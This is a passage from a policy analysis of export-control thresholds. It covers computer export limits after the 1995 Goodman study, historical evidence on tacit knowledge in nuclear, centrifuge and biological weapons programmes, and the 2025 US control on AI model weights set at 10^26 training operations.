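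The term "US person" is also broad. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies it to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. A Chinese researcher on a work visa in California is therefore a US person under the support rule, so she may need a licence to help a weapons programme in China. She is also a foreign person under the deemed export rule, so her employer may need a licence to show her a controlled file.

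This rule fits unwritten know-how best, because it covers the help itself and doesn't depend on identifying a piece of technology. But it is hard to enforce, because prosecutors have to show what the adviser knew, and a conversation leaves fewer traces than a shipment. The knowledge requirement also works better for a seller with a few known customers than for a company that serves millions of anonymous users.

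### Fundamental research and published information

The General Technology Note exempts "basic scientific research", meaning work to learn fundamental principles that is "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The US exemption for "fundamental research", which goes back to a 1985 presidential directive, is wider because it includes applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. A university project on cheaper ways to train AI models would be hard to exempt under the international wording because it has a practical aim, but it would probably qualify under the US rule if the researchers intended to publish. A company's private work on the same question would not qualify under either.

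The US exemption for fundamental research doesn't cover everything in the laboratory. Technology that a sponsor gives researchers at the start may still need a licence, and so may the equipment. In 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security also proposed to exclude software from the exemption, but the section title in its *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) refers to "technology" or "software" that results from fundamental research.

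Published information is also exempt, whoever produced it and for whatever purpose. In 2015, BIS proposed to treat unclassified technology or software as "published" once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", not counting copyright as a restriction. BIS described this wording as substantially the same as that of the multilateral regimes.

Model weights that anyone can download seem to fit this well if their licence allows redistribution, as the popular MIT and Apache licences do. It matters little whether weights are really technology, as BIS treated them in January 2025, because the regulations would not cover them at all if they were neither technology nor software.

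Other licences are harder to classify. Meta's licences for its Llama models let users redistribute the weights, but required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. This condition mainly restricts who may use the model, so the weights could still count as published, although a lawyer could argue otherwise. A developer that approves each applicant and forbids them to share the file has probably not published it, even if thousands of people have a copy. The 2015 wording also doesn't specify who must make the information public, so it is unclear whether weights count as published if a thief posts them online.

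On a plain reading, the exemption would let a company post controlled weights for the whole world without a licence, even though it would need one to send them to a single laboratory in Beijing. Exempting information that everyone already has is sensible because a licence can no longer keep it from anybody, but until the weights are first published, the government can still prevent their spread. Publication would also take the weights outside the catch-all rules on items, though not outside the rule on support by US persons.

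BIS has departed from the exemption for published material before. Encryption source code printed in a book is outside its regulations, but the same code in electronic form can remain subject to them after publication. A government that wanted to control the release of open weights could write a similar exception.

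## Checking that the technology can still be withheld: the case of computer exports

Ordinary sales can put a product beyond the control of export licences, as publication does for model weights, but more slowly. A manufacturer sells computers through dealers, buyers resell them, and after a few years nobody knows where they all are. A government that wants to set a threshold therefore has to check that it can still withhold the products above that threshold.

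US officials repeatedly faced this problem with computers, because an office workstation could match a machine that had counted as a supercomputer a few years earlier. In 1995 the Commerce and Defense departments sponsored a study to give the limits a sounder basis. The study, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), sets out a procedure that either produces a range of defensible limits or shows that none exists.

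### Three premises and two bounds

The procedure starts from three premises. First, some problems of great importance to national security require a high-performance computer, or can be solved only in a badly degraded form without one. Second, some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to pursue such problems. A country that can simulate an advanced fighter but cannot manufacture one gains little from the simulation. Third, the computers have features that make control practical. If either of the first two premises fails, there is no reason for a control, and if the third fails, a control won't work.

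The lower bound is the level of performance already too widespread to control. Goodman and colleagues set it at the higher of two figures: the performance of the best computer available in the countries of concern, and that of the best Western computer that sellers and officials could no longer keep track of. The first figure is close to what US export law calls foreign availability, meaning that a country can get a comparable product from non-US sources in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. In 1995 the second figure set the bound. Western workstations with several processors had by then overtaken India's Param 8600, which was introduced in 1992 and had a peak speed of 1.5 billion operations a second.

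The study judged whether a Western machine was controllable by its size, age, price, sales channels and the number already sold. Companies' estimates of how many installations they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Upgrades were a particular difficulty. In March 1994 a Silicon Graphics PowerChallenge cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with the full 18. A buyer could import the small version without trouble and add processor boards later, without the maker's help or knowledge. The study assumed that a model of this kind became uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale, though it allowed that one year might be closer for some models.

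They measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second, or Mtops, the unit that export rules then used. Their lower bound was about 4,200 Mtops in 1995, and they expected it to rise to 4,800 in 1996, 7,600 in 1997 and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade.

The upper bound comes from the military applications. Officials list the important ones that need more than the lower bound, and find the one that needs the least. A limit set higher than this would release the computers that the application requires. A threshold is therefore defensible only if

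*lower bound ≤ threshold ≤ upper bound*

Applications that need less computing power than the lower bound don't count, because their users can already get the computers. If every important application falls into that group, there is no upper bound, so no limit is worth setting.

### What the applications needed

Goodman and colleagues asked engineers for the smallest computer that could do each job, which was often much smaller than the one they were using. Engineers found the question odd, since they were used to asking for more computing power, and the authors warned that some answers were rather subjective. These are some of the results, in Mtops:

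| Application | Computer used or planned | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation nuclear weapon | Mechanical calculators | None |
| F-117A stealth aircraft design | 189 | 0.8 |
| F-22 fighter design | 958 | Probably 189 |
| A candidate joint strike aircraft | 4,864 | 3,485 |
| Shipboard infrared tracking of cruise missiles | About 13,000 | About 7,400 |
| Seabed modelling for sonar in shallow water | Typically 21,125 | 8,000 to 9,600 |
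| Military weather forecasts at 45 km resolution | 10,625 | Over 10,000 |
| Modelling turbulent flow around quiet submarines | 21,125 | 21,125 |

With the lower bound at 4,200, export controls could no longer deny anyone the computing power for the first four, or for more than two-thirds of the weapons research and design applications for which the authors had data. Code-breaking, one of the traditional reasons for the controls, no longer justified them either, because many cheap machines can share the search for an encryption key.

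Of the remaining applications, one group needed at least about 7,000 Mtops and another at least about 10,000. A cautious government would therefore treat 7,000 as the upper bound. The paper found little reason to go higher, since a limit between 7,000 and 10,000 would give up control of several significant applications for a small gain in sales. A limit between 4,200 and 5,000 would cover everything that could still be controlled, but it would soon be out of date.

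President Clinton announced new limits in October 1995 that took effect in January 1996. For a group of countries that included Russia and China, exporters needed a licence to sell a computer above 7,000 Mtops to a civilian buyer or above 2,000 Mtops to a military buyer. According to Georgia Tech, where Goodman later worked, *Building on the Basics* provided much of the basis for the change. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, also examined the study when it reviewed the case for the new limits.

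The 7,000 limit passed the test in 1996, but by the authors' own projection the lower bound would overtake it within about a year. The government kept it until 1999. A simple formula gives the time that a limit has left:

*years left = doubling time of the lower bound × log₂(limit ÷ lower bound today)*

A rise from 4,200 Mtops in mid-1995 to 16,000 at the end of 1999 means a doubling about every 2.3 years. At that rate, a limit that protected the weather forecasts at 10,000 Mtops would last 2.9 years, until the middle of 1998, and one that protected the submarine modelling at 21,125 would last 5.4 years, until late 2000. Both estimates are somewhat too long, because the lower bound was expected to pass 16,000 before the decade ended. Better algorithms can also reduce the computing power an application needs, so the upper bound may fall as the lower one rises.

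### From 195 to 190,000 Mtops

The United States and Japan, then the main makers of supercomputers, began coordinating their exports in 1984. At first they kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines and added new ones that exceeded 100 million floating-point operations a second. In 1991 they replaced the list with a limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops). Within two years workstations had reached that limit, and a Silicon Graphics employee complained about it to President Clinton when he visited the company. The administration wanted to raise the limit to 2,000 Mtops but settled with Japan on 1,500 Mtops, which took effect in February 1994.

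That limit became outdated even faster. Starting in 1992, workstation makers put several ordinary microprocessors into one machine with a shared memory, and the performance of these machines rose about a hundredfold in three years. By mid-1995, sixteen months after the limit was set, the lower bound was nearly three times the limit. The makers were selling to banks and other businesses that processed many transactions, so military demand had little to do with how fast performance rose.

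The same trend ended the 7,000 limit. In August 2000 the President announced a limit of 28,000 Mtops for countries like Russia and China, according to GAO's *Export Controls*. This was already more than the most demanding application in the table required. By early 2003 the figure on the control list was 190,000, nearly a thousand times the 1991 limit, which means it had doubled about every 14 months on average.

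Political procedure made it harder to keep the thresholds up to date. Under a law of November 1997, exporters also had to notify the Commerce Department before selling machines between 2,000 and 7,000 Mtops to the countries in the Russia and China group. Any increase in the notification level had to wait 180 days for Congress to review it. In May 2000 the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs considered a bill that would have written tests for foreign availability and mass-market status into export law (*Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers*, 2000). Together, these tests cover both parts of the lower bound. A test for foreign availability alone would have missed the workstations of 1995, which were mostly American.

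Clusters were the other threat to the limits. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers joined by a network and programmed to share a task. Goodman and colleagues pointed out that a cluster is only as controllable as its most controllable component, and it might have no controllable components. The workstations and network cards were on general sale, and the software was free on the internet.

The paper still did not use clusters to set the lower bound, because the processors in a cluster exchange data slowly. The delay hardly matters when each processor can work alone, but it matters a great deal in a weather forecast, where each patch of air affects its neighbours. In one test, researchers ran a weather model on up to 16 workstations rated at about 40 Mtops each. The cluster's nominal total was 640 Mtops, yet it took four times as long as a single Cray processor rated at 500. Adding workstations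 beyond the eighth barely helped. The decision was reasonable in 1995, but it depended on networks staying slow, and faster ones were already on the way.

### Why the unit had to change

The weather test also shows what was wrong with Mtops. Officials could calculate the rating from a machine's specifications, without running any software, and use it to pick out sales that needed a closer look. The rating reflected processor speed and the length of the numbers the processors handled, but it ignored memory size and took very little account of how fast processors could exchange data. Two machines with the same rating could differ greatly in what they could do, and there was no approved way to rate a cluster of workstations.

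As clusters improved, this became harder to ignore. Fergusson (2003), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, described critics who thought the unit no longer reflected the technology, but there was no consensus on a replacement. Fergusson's January 2006 update still set out the computer industry's case against the unit.

In April 2006 BIS switched to a unit called adjusted peak performance, which counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. Each processor's peak speed is multiplied by a weight, and the results are added:

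*adjusted peak performance = sum of (weight × peak 64-bit speed)*

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, the specialised kind in traditional Crays, and 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second, which a machine built from ordinary microprocessors reached at a peak of 2.5 trillion operations a second and a vector machine at about 0.83 trillion. The limit is therefore looser for commodity hardware, which fits the lower-bound argument. But the formula leaves out memory and the network, and governments have had to raise this limit repeatedly too. The formula also suits scientific simulation better than AI, which mostly uses lower-precision numbers. The 2026 limits on AI chips use a different rating.

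### "Slower on less"

Some critics also argued that people who say an application needs a supercomputer may only mean that one would be convenient. Goodman and colleagues conceded much of this. They found that most weapons research programmes could use less powerful computers if their schedules were not tight. American programmes often bought the fastest computer because long runs left expensive engineers idle, but a state with cheaper engineers and more patience might accept the longer runs.

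The reply is that time and quality also matter to a programme. A ship's computer must track an incoming missile before it hits, and a weather forecast must be ready before the period it covers. Speed also helps designers, because those who get results overnight can try more designs and will probably end up with a better one.

Delays can also add up until a project is impractical. One submarine design project needed at least 2,000 runs of 10 to 20 hours each on a Cray rated at 21,125 Mtops, which is 2.3 to 4.6 years of computing. On a machine at the 1995 lower bound, rated a fifth as high, the work would take roughly 11 to 23 years if speed fell in proportion. A foreign programme could recover the lost time by buying five such machines and dividing up the runs, but only if the designers didn't need the result of one run to plan the next and each machine had enough memory for the job.

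Other cases were less clear-cut. The developers of a new type of submarine detector said that on clusters an overnight task would take up to two weeks and give less accurate results, which was unacceptable "by U.S. standards". A poorer programme might accept both drawbacks, so a minimum based on American expectations is partly a superiority threshold, even if officials present it as what the application needs. The study also acknowledged that scientists with poor hardware may write better algorithms to compensate, and that it had no good way of comparing Russian or Chinese methods with American ones.

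GAO's 1998 report *Export Controls* found that when the executive branch relaxed the controls, it had not worked out how particular countries might use fast computers for military purposes, or what performance they would need, except for nuclear weapons. Without that information, officials could only partly test the second premise. Goodman's team had spent about three months on the whole study and had itself asked for a much fuller survey of applications.

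In 1998, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer published a second study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, which concluded that controls on computers were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They could easily find military applications, but few that strongly met all three conditions: the application was extremely important, a country of concern was likely to pursue it effectively, and that work would be severely delayed without computers that governments could still control. The government raised the limits again the next year.

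### A threshold that moves by itself

A government could set a rule for updating the threshold instead of a fixed number that quickly goes out of date. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called static supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested an index that would change with the technology.

John Moolenaar (2025), chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, proposed a "rolling technical threshold" for AI chips in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. American companies could sell China chips that are at most slightly better than the best chips China makes itself in commercial quantities. Officials would compare chips on processing performance, performance density, memory bandwidth and the speed of connections between chips. They would reset the threshold each year based on an intelligence assessment of Chinese production. The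 same threshold would apply to Chinese customers who rent chips through American cloud companies.

Moolenaar objected mainly to limits tied to American technology, such as selling China the fourth-best American chip. That chip improves whenever American chips do, even if Chinese industry makes no progress. American exports would raise a limit tied to Chinese production only if they helped Chinese chipmakers improve.

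He also proposed capping China's total computing power, imported and domestic, at 10% of America's. This would address clustering, in which a buyer makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Moolenaar cited a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while American companies were deploying about 14 million. If all chips were equally powerful and only that year's counted, the cap would be 1.4 million chips, leaving room for 1.2 million imports. The real allowance could be quite different, because chips vary in power and the cap covers existing computing power as well as new chips.

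The proposal follows the 1995 procedure for the lower bound but has no upper bound. It is a superiority threshold, because it doesn't name a military application that chips above the threshold would make possible, and its stated aims are to preserve American dominance and keep Chinese customers dependent on American hardware. Its limit would depend on an intelligence estimate that exporters couldn't check, and a Chinese company might have reason to hide or exaggerate its output. BIS instead chose fixed performance figures for its January 2026 rule.

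### The same questions for AI models

Officials who want to control model weights can start with the harmful task and ask which is the weakest model that would give a programme enough help to complete it. Tests of the newest model don't answer this question, just as the Cray in a laboratory didn't show how much computing power a design project needed. Testers would also have to try weaker models and give them more time and more attempts, because a programme that can't get the best model may well do the same. They would also have to consider several weaker models working together.

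The second premise holds only if the user could act on the model's advice. A model that helps design a pathogen may be of little help to a group without a laboratory, but it could greatly help a state that has one.

To set the lower bound, officials need to identify the best model that the user can already download, buy access to from a foreign company, or train domestically. This bound depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. If a freely available model is already good enough for the task, no threshold on weights will prevent the user from doing it, though a government might still want one to preserve a lead.

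The unit of measurement also needs checking. Like Mtops, training compute is easy to calculate, but it may be just as unreliable a guide to whether a model can do a particular task. An official could test this by looking for models with similar training compute but very different results on that task.

Goodman and colleagues recommended reviewing the bounds at least once a year, and suggested that those who want looser controls should share the burden of showing that an application has become uncontrollable. An annual review may be too slow for weights. Computers became uncontrollable over a year or two as thousands of units spread, but one copy of a weights file posted online could raise the lower bound to that model's level within days. An AI rule would therefore need a way to revise the threshold between reviews.

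## What weapons programmes could not learn from documents

Export controls on technology mostly cover written information, such as drawings, manuals and computer files. If that information is enough to make a weapon, keeping the files from a weapons programme also keeps the capability from it. If the programme also needs skills that nobody has written down, a leaked file does less damage, and controls on files alone miss part of what the programme needs.

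*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) made the best-known case that nuclear weapons depend on such skills. The two sociologists distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy, from tacit knowledge, which they pick up by practice or from someone who already has it. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, because children learn it by trying and most people who can ride couldn't write down how.

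Documents are easy to copy, but a new team has to build up tacit skill for itself, and there is no reason in principle why the second team should find this easier than the first. The skill can also be lost. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if every government stopped designing nuclear weapons for about two generations, later designers would partly have to reinvent them, even with all the old drawings.

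### Relearning the bomb

Their evidence starts with Los Alamos, the American wartime laboratory, where physicists badly underestimated the work. MacKenzie (1996) gives the numbers in *Knowing Machines*, a collection that reprints the article. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plans had room for 43 people, but less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Physicists already understood most of the nuclear physics when the laboratory opened, and much of the extra effort went into engineering problems that had looked simple.

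MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. They heard that a new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and failed. In the factories, written specifications were never complete enough to guarantee an identical copy, so production workers learned to fill the gaps.

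Some of these people had a reason to stress judgement, because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests and argued that designers need tests to develop judgement. But the minority who favoured a ban agreed that tacit knowledge mattered. A more serious limitation is that most of these people had worked on sophisticated weapons with small margins for error. A sufficiency threshold concerns a crude first weapon, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that crude weapons leave more room for error.

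In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb. The Soviet team copied it because that seemed safer than using its own design, but still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, asked for 70 people. Officials asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work.

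More than twenty members of Britain's wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them helped write a manual from memory so that the British project could avoid repeating the American work. A 1944 plan for an atomic research establishment assumed fewer than 400 staff, including those working on reactors. By early 1952 the programme had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them working on weapons. The team had set out to copy the American bomb but ended up changing the design.

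US officials say China gave Pakistan even better documents, the design of a bomb that had already worked in a test. Pakistan still needed several years to master an important part of the weapon.

These are the approximate times that MacKenzie and Spinardi give:

| Country | Work began | First test or weapon | Years taken | Further years to a hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 7 |
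| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 8 |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 3 |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | 10 | – |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | – |

None of the later programmes was faster than the first, although each could draw on more published information. This suggests that published information was not enough, but the times don't measure how hard it is to design a bomb. Every country in the table also had to produce its own plutonium or highly enriched uranium before it could test a bomb, and some governments were in more of a hurry or had more money. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge all this, and also that other countries' first tests seem to have succeeded, which counts against a strong version of their argument. The faster progress to hydrogen bombs in three of the four later cases suggests to them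 that tacit knowledge matters most for the first step.

Fuchs's material and an official American history published in 1945 did help the Soviet team, giving it the confidence to try fewer approaches at once. Simply knowing that a bomb was possible helped too, and export licensing could not have withheld that knowledge. The British test of 1952 weakened the French belief that only a superpower could build a bomb.

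### The Nth Country Experiment

The American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran a more direct test. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), it wanted to know what a few capable physicists with no background in nuclear weapons could do using only unclassified information. Analysts used "Nth country" for whichever state might get the bomb next.

David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, began work in spring 1964. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, the physicists could read only open literature, but they could use the laboratory's computers and get unclassified technical support. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no one's facial expression could give them a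 hint.

The laboratory expected the experiment to last a year, but it took three. The physicists worked part-time and spent about three person-years on it. Their design was detailed enough for a machine shop to make. The weapon was too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or lorry. Dobson recalled that James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited their report, told them the weapon would have produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima.

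Three people, working from public sources, designed a weapon that experts thought would work. Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, they knew that a bomb could be built and had two decades of published research on related subjects.

But nobody asked them to build it, so they didn't have to make plutonium, manufacture the parts, recruit a workforce or carry out a test. In their report, they assumed that the country already had suitable laboratories, factories and workshops. They estimated that plutonium production plants would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff.

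The physicists thought their design was credible without a test, but they didn't learn that experts agreed until after their final briefing at Livermore. A real Nth country might have had no experienced designers to ask. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. These three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and the laboratory had picked them for their ability to work independently. Frank told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb, but that most technical people would consider understanding much harder to transfer.

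Fulton (1967), a State Department official who attended a briefing on the study, told his colleagues in *Briefing on Nth Country Study* that the result still had "control implications". By then a country with a few very good physicists and access to computers could probably have produced a plausible first design without any secret documents. Controls on design information could still slow a weaker team or keep a more advanced weapon out of reach. To stop a crude weapon, governments had to rely mainly on controlling the nuclear material and the means of making it.

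### Centrifuges, with and without the Khan network

Gas centrifuges spin at high speed to enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge blueprints from the Dutch plant of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company. According to the National Security Archive's *It would "Not be too Difficult" to Build a Secret Plant* (2012), Pakistan bought dual-use equipment from several foreign suppliers and had a secret enrichment plant within a few years. Khan had worked for one of Urenco's Dutch subcontractors, so Pakistan gained his experience as well as the drawings.

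He later sold designs and parts to other countries. In 2004 he admitted running a smuggling ring that had supplied at least three of them, according to Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*. The known customers were Iran, Libya and North Korea, whose weapons programmes had very different results.

Libya received centrifuges, parts and documents on weapon design, but never built a working enrichment plant. It gave up the programme in December 2003, and some of the equipment went to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* shows. Iran kept its programme largely secret until 2002 and announced in 2006 that it had enriched uranium, more than a decade after its first purchases. North Korea, which already had a nuclear industry, showed American visitors a centrifuge plant in 2010.

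The three countries bought different packages and faced different kinds of foreign pressure. Even so, Libya shows that a government can have money, drawings and parts and still fail to produce anything.

When Iraq was trying to build centrifuges in the late 1980s, it benefited more from people than from documents. *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, from exportcontrols.info, describes how a German company, H+H, sold Iraq equipment and put it in touch with German centrifuge experts. The experts changed the programme so much that Iraq would probably have had centrifuge facilities by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. The US rule on support by US persons covers this kind of help.

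Skilled people don't always move when governments fear they will. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many officials expected its weapons scientists to leave for rogue states, but Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* notes that this exodus didn't happen.

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, takes a much less favourable view of export controls. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly any state can build a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help or controlled goods. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that technology was once a barrier but gradually stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing tools became better than centrifuges required. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges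 independently, and some, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb.

The teams could be very small. In 1960 the US Atomic Energy Commission had Union Carbide develop a centrifuge, partly to see how easily other countries could do it. By Kemp's account, a team of at most 15 people learned to make all the parts and ran a group of linked machines within 15 months. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's estimate that a plant able to supply one bomb a year might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

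Union Carbide's team didn't learn everything from documents, however. Its machine drew on a Soviet design that Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, had worked on as a prisoner in the Soviet Union and later reproduced at the University of Virginia. It is hard to tell how much more slowly the team would have worked without him. *Hybrid knowledge* (Krige, 2012) reports that British and American engineers also exchanged centrifuge know-how in person during the 1960s.

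Union Carbide was less confident than Kemp about poorer countries. In February 1960, before its own development work began, it estimated that highly industrial countries would need about 5 years to produce weapons uranium, intermediate ones about 6.5, and non-industrial ones about 8, with help from an industrial country. Kemp could reply that manufacturing has improved enormously since then and the old machine is no harder to build.

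Kemp and MacKenzie disagree less than they seem to, because Kemp doesn't claim that documents are enough either. He says a state must be able to run a research and development programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq were limited by their political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions. A competent team can relearn the missing skill by experiment. They disagree about how long that takes and how many countries can manage it.

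If Kemp is right, technology sufficient to build a basic centrifuge has been too widespread to withhold for decades, and no export threshold could keep a competent state from building one. Controls could still slow a badly organised programme, as he accepts, and make better machines harder to get. Dennis, in *The Less Apparent Component*, sees value in such a delay, because the time a country spends acquiring tacit knowledge gives other governments time to act.

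Secrecy rules also came too late. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012) points out that when the United States tried to classify centrifuge work again in 1960, the key developments were coming from non-Americans working abroad. Tighter rules would have restricted American researchers while Europeans continued to work freely.

### Biological programmes with money and documents

*What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015) credits Kathleen Vogel, who studies the social side of weapons science, with the point that biological weapons take a lot of tacit knowledge. Adalja used to add this point when he presented what he calls the standard narrative, which he says he had done countless times. In that narrative, biological weapons might seem easier to make because microbes occur in nature and laboratory methods keep getting simpler. The narrative also includes a 2008 prediction by a US commission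 on weapons of mass destruction that there would be an attack by 2013, most likely with a biological weapon.

Vogel examined how an American laboratory made poliovirus in 2002 from the virus's published genetic sequence. The announcement caused alarm because anyone could read the sequence and the method. She found that the work also depended on skills that the laboratory's members had learned over years and that other scientists had trouble reproducing from the written method.

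In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied whole programmes and found that how they organised and managed people could matter as much as what they owned. In one case, a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, received an older military plant's written procedures for making anthrax weapons. The Soviet state could transfer its own files freely, but the Stepnogorsk plant still needed several years, and specialists from other plants, to produce the weapons.

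The same problems appeared in smaller programmes, including those of South Africa and the sect Aum Shinrikyo. Aum had plenty of money and several trained scientists, but its attempted biological attacks are not known to have made anyone ill. Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) concludes that biological weapons programmes have rarely achieved the expected results, however much their sponsors spent.

People in a secret weapons programme can't easily consult outside experts, and managers may keep teams apart to prevent leaks, so someone who has solved a problem never meets the person who needs the answer. Export controls and inspections may therefore help even when they intercept nothing, because a programme that has to hide will probably learn more slowly.

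These cases don't prove that the next programme will fail. There are only a few of them, governments still keep many records secret, and the failed programmes usually had several problems at once. A better-managed group might succeed with the same documents. Most of the cases also predate much of today's laboratory equipment and software.

### When a product replaces the skill

MacKenzie and Spinardi considered the objection that a programme can buy technology as a "black box", a product that works without its user knowing how. A computer can do calculations that once took rooms full of people, and modern machine tools take less skill to operate. Laboratory kits can replace careful preparation, and automation can replace manual skill. Expert software could also replace the experienced colleague who suggests why an experiment failed.

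MacKenzie and Spinardi used Iraq's weapon design programme as a test. From the mid-1970s it had money, trained scientists, good computers, useful software and a thorough collection of published research. It also bought specialised equipment from several Western countries. Yet by 1991 it had no settled, practical design, and they cite a shortage of skilled people as its main weakness. Lack of skill was not the only cause, since an Israeli air raid in 1981 had destroyed the programme's probable source of plutonium and governments had intercepted some of its purchases.

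Iraq shows that the products of the 1980s could not make up for those gaps, but this is weak evidence about later products. Kemp's centrifuge study suggests that ordinary tools can replace skills that were once rare. *Notes on "Barriers to Bioweapons"*, a set of detailed reading notes on Ouagrham-Gormley's book, similarly doubts that the barriers she describes in biology will survive future progress.

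A kit can make controls easier to apply because the supplier keeps the skill and can refuse to sell. The government can also put the product on a control list, which it can't do with an experienced technician's judgement. Software, including model weights, is harder to control once it leaves the supplier.

To test whether a product replaces skill, researchers could give three groups of beginners the same harmless laboratory task and the same written instructions. One group would also get the kit or software, another would spend a few weeks with an expert, and the third would have only the instructions. If the group with the product completed the task as often as the group with the expert, and both did much better than the third group, the product would be replacing some of the tacit knowledge. Written exams can't show this because the missing skill may not appear in a written answer. A 2026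 trial of AI help for novices used practical laboratory work.

They would have to test the whole sequence of work, because a kit may remove one difficulty but leave the hardest one. They could also measure what share of laboratories reproduce a published method without visiting or calling its inventors. The objection would be stronger if that share rose after a kit came out, and weaker if laboratories kept hiring people who already had experience of the method.

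A trial in which the product made no difference would be less informative, because most trials last weeks and use beginners, whereas a state can hire experienced scientists and give them years to practise.

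## Setting a threshold for weights by training compute

Model weights are another product that might replace skill. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS put them on its control list for the first time. It set the threshold by training compute because it needed a number that exporters could calculate themselves, as they do from a chip's data sheet.

The control on weights was a single entry, 4E091, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips. Exporters would have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, though companies from 18 US partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, would have been largely exempt. Officials would still have refused most applications for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, which include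 China. Each remaining country would have been allocated the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 2025 to 2027, and operators of approved data centres could have had more. The chip controls supported the weights control, which would do little against a buyer with enough chips to train a similar model.

### What entry 4E091 covered

The entry covered the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations, unless an exclusion applied. The count included the main training run and every later stage, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and selecting data. BIS used a one-layer network to explain the usual figure of six operations per weight per token. Running a piece of data through the layer takes one multiplication and one addition for each weight, and working backwards to find how each weight should change takes another four.

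The entry did not cover the model's architecture, code or training recipe. BIS argued that rivals can often find publicly available architecture and code or reverse-engineer them, but can't train their own weights without thousands of advanced chips.

The entry did not cover published weights, regardless of their training compute. BIS knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations at the time. It judged that the benefits of publication, for instance to safety researchers and small companies, outweighed the risks for now.

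BIS also wanted to spare closed models that were no better than something anyone could download, since nobody would have a reason to steal them. Officials would take the most capable published model, judged by a set of widely used benchmarks. They would then estimate how many operations someone using the most efficient published methods would need to match it. A closed model trained with fewer operations than that was free of the control. If R stands for the estimate, the real threshold was

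*threshold = the larger of 10^26 and R*

R could be lower than the compute the open model's developer actually used if the developer had trained the model inefficiently. To give exporters some certainty, BIS added that the figure should not fall as methods improve. It could therefore only rise, and would do so whenever somebody published a better model.

Like the lower bound that Goodman and colleagues proposed for computers, this exempted whatever the buyer could already get. It also meant that a Chinese developer could free American companies' weights from control by publishing a better model.

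The test had odd results because it compared compute rather than capability. A closed model could be much better than the best open one and still need no licence if its developer had a secret method that used less compute. BIS wrote that closed developers had such methods. A wasteful developer, meanwhile, might need a licence for a mediocre model. In its introduction to the rule, BIS described the exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, which would have been a different test.

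### Why 10^26

BIS did not set the threshold below 10^26 because companies already stored such models around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so a control on them would not work. It did not set the threshold higher because experts across the US government agreed that models at or above 10^26 would "significantly reduce the barriers" to activities that threaten national security.

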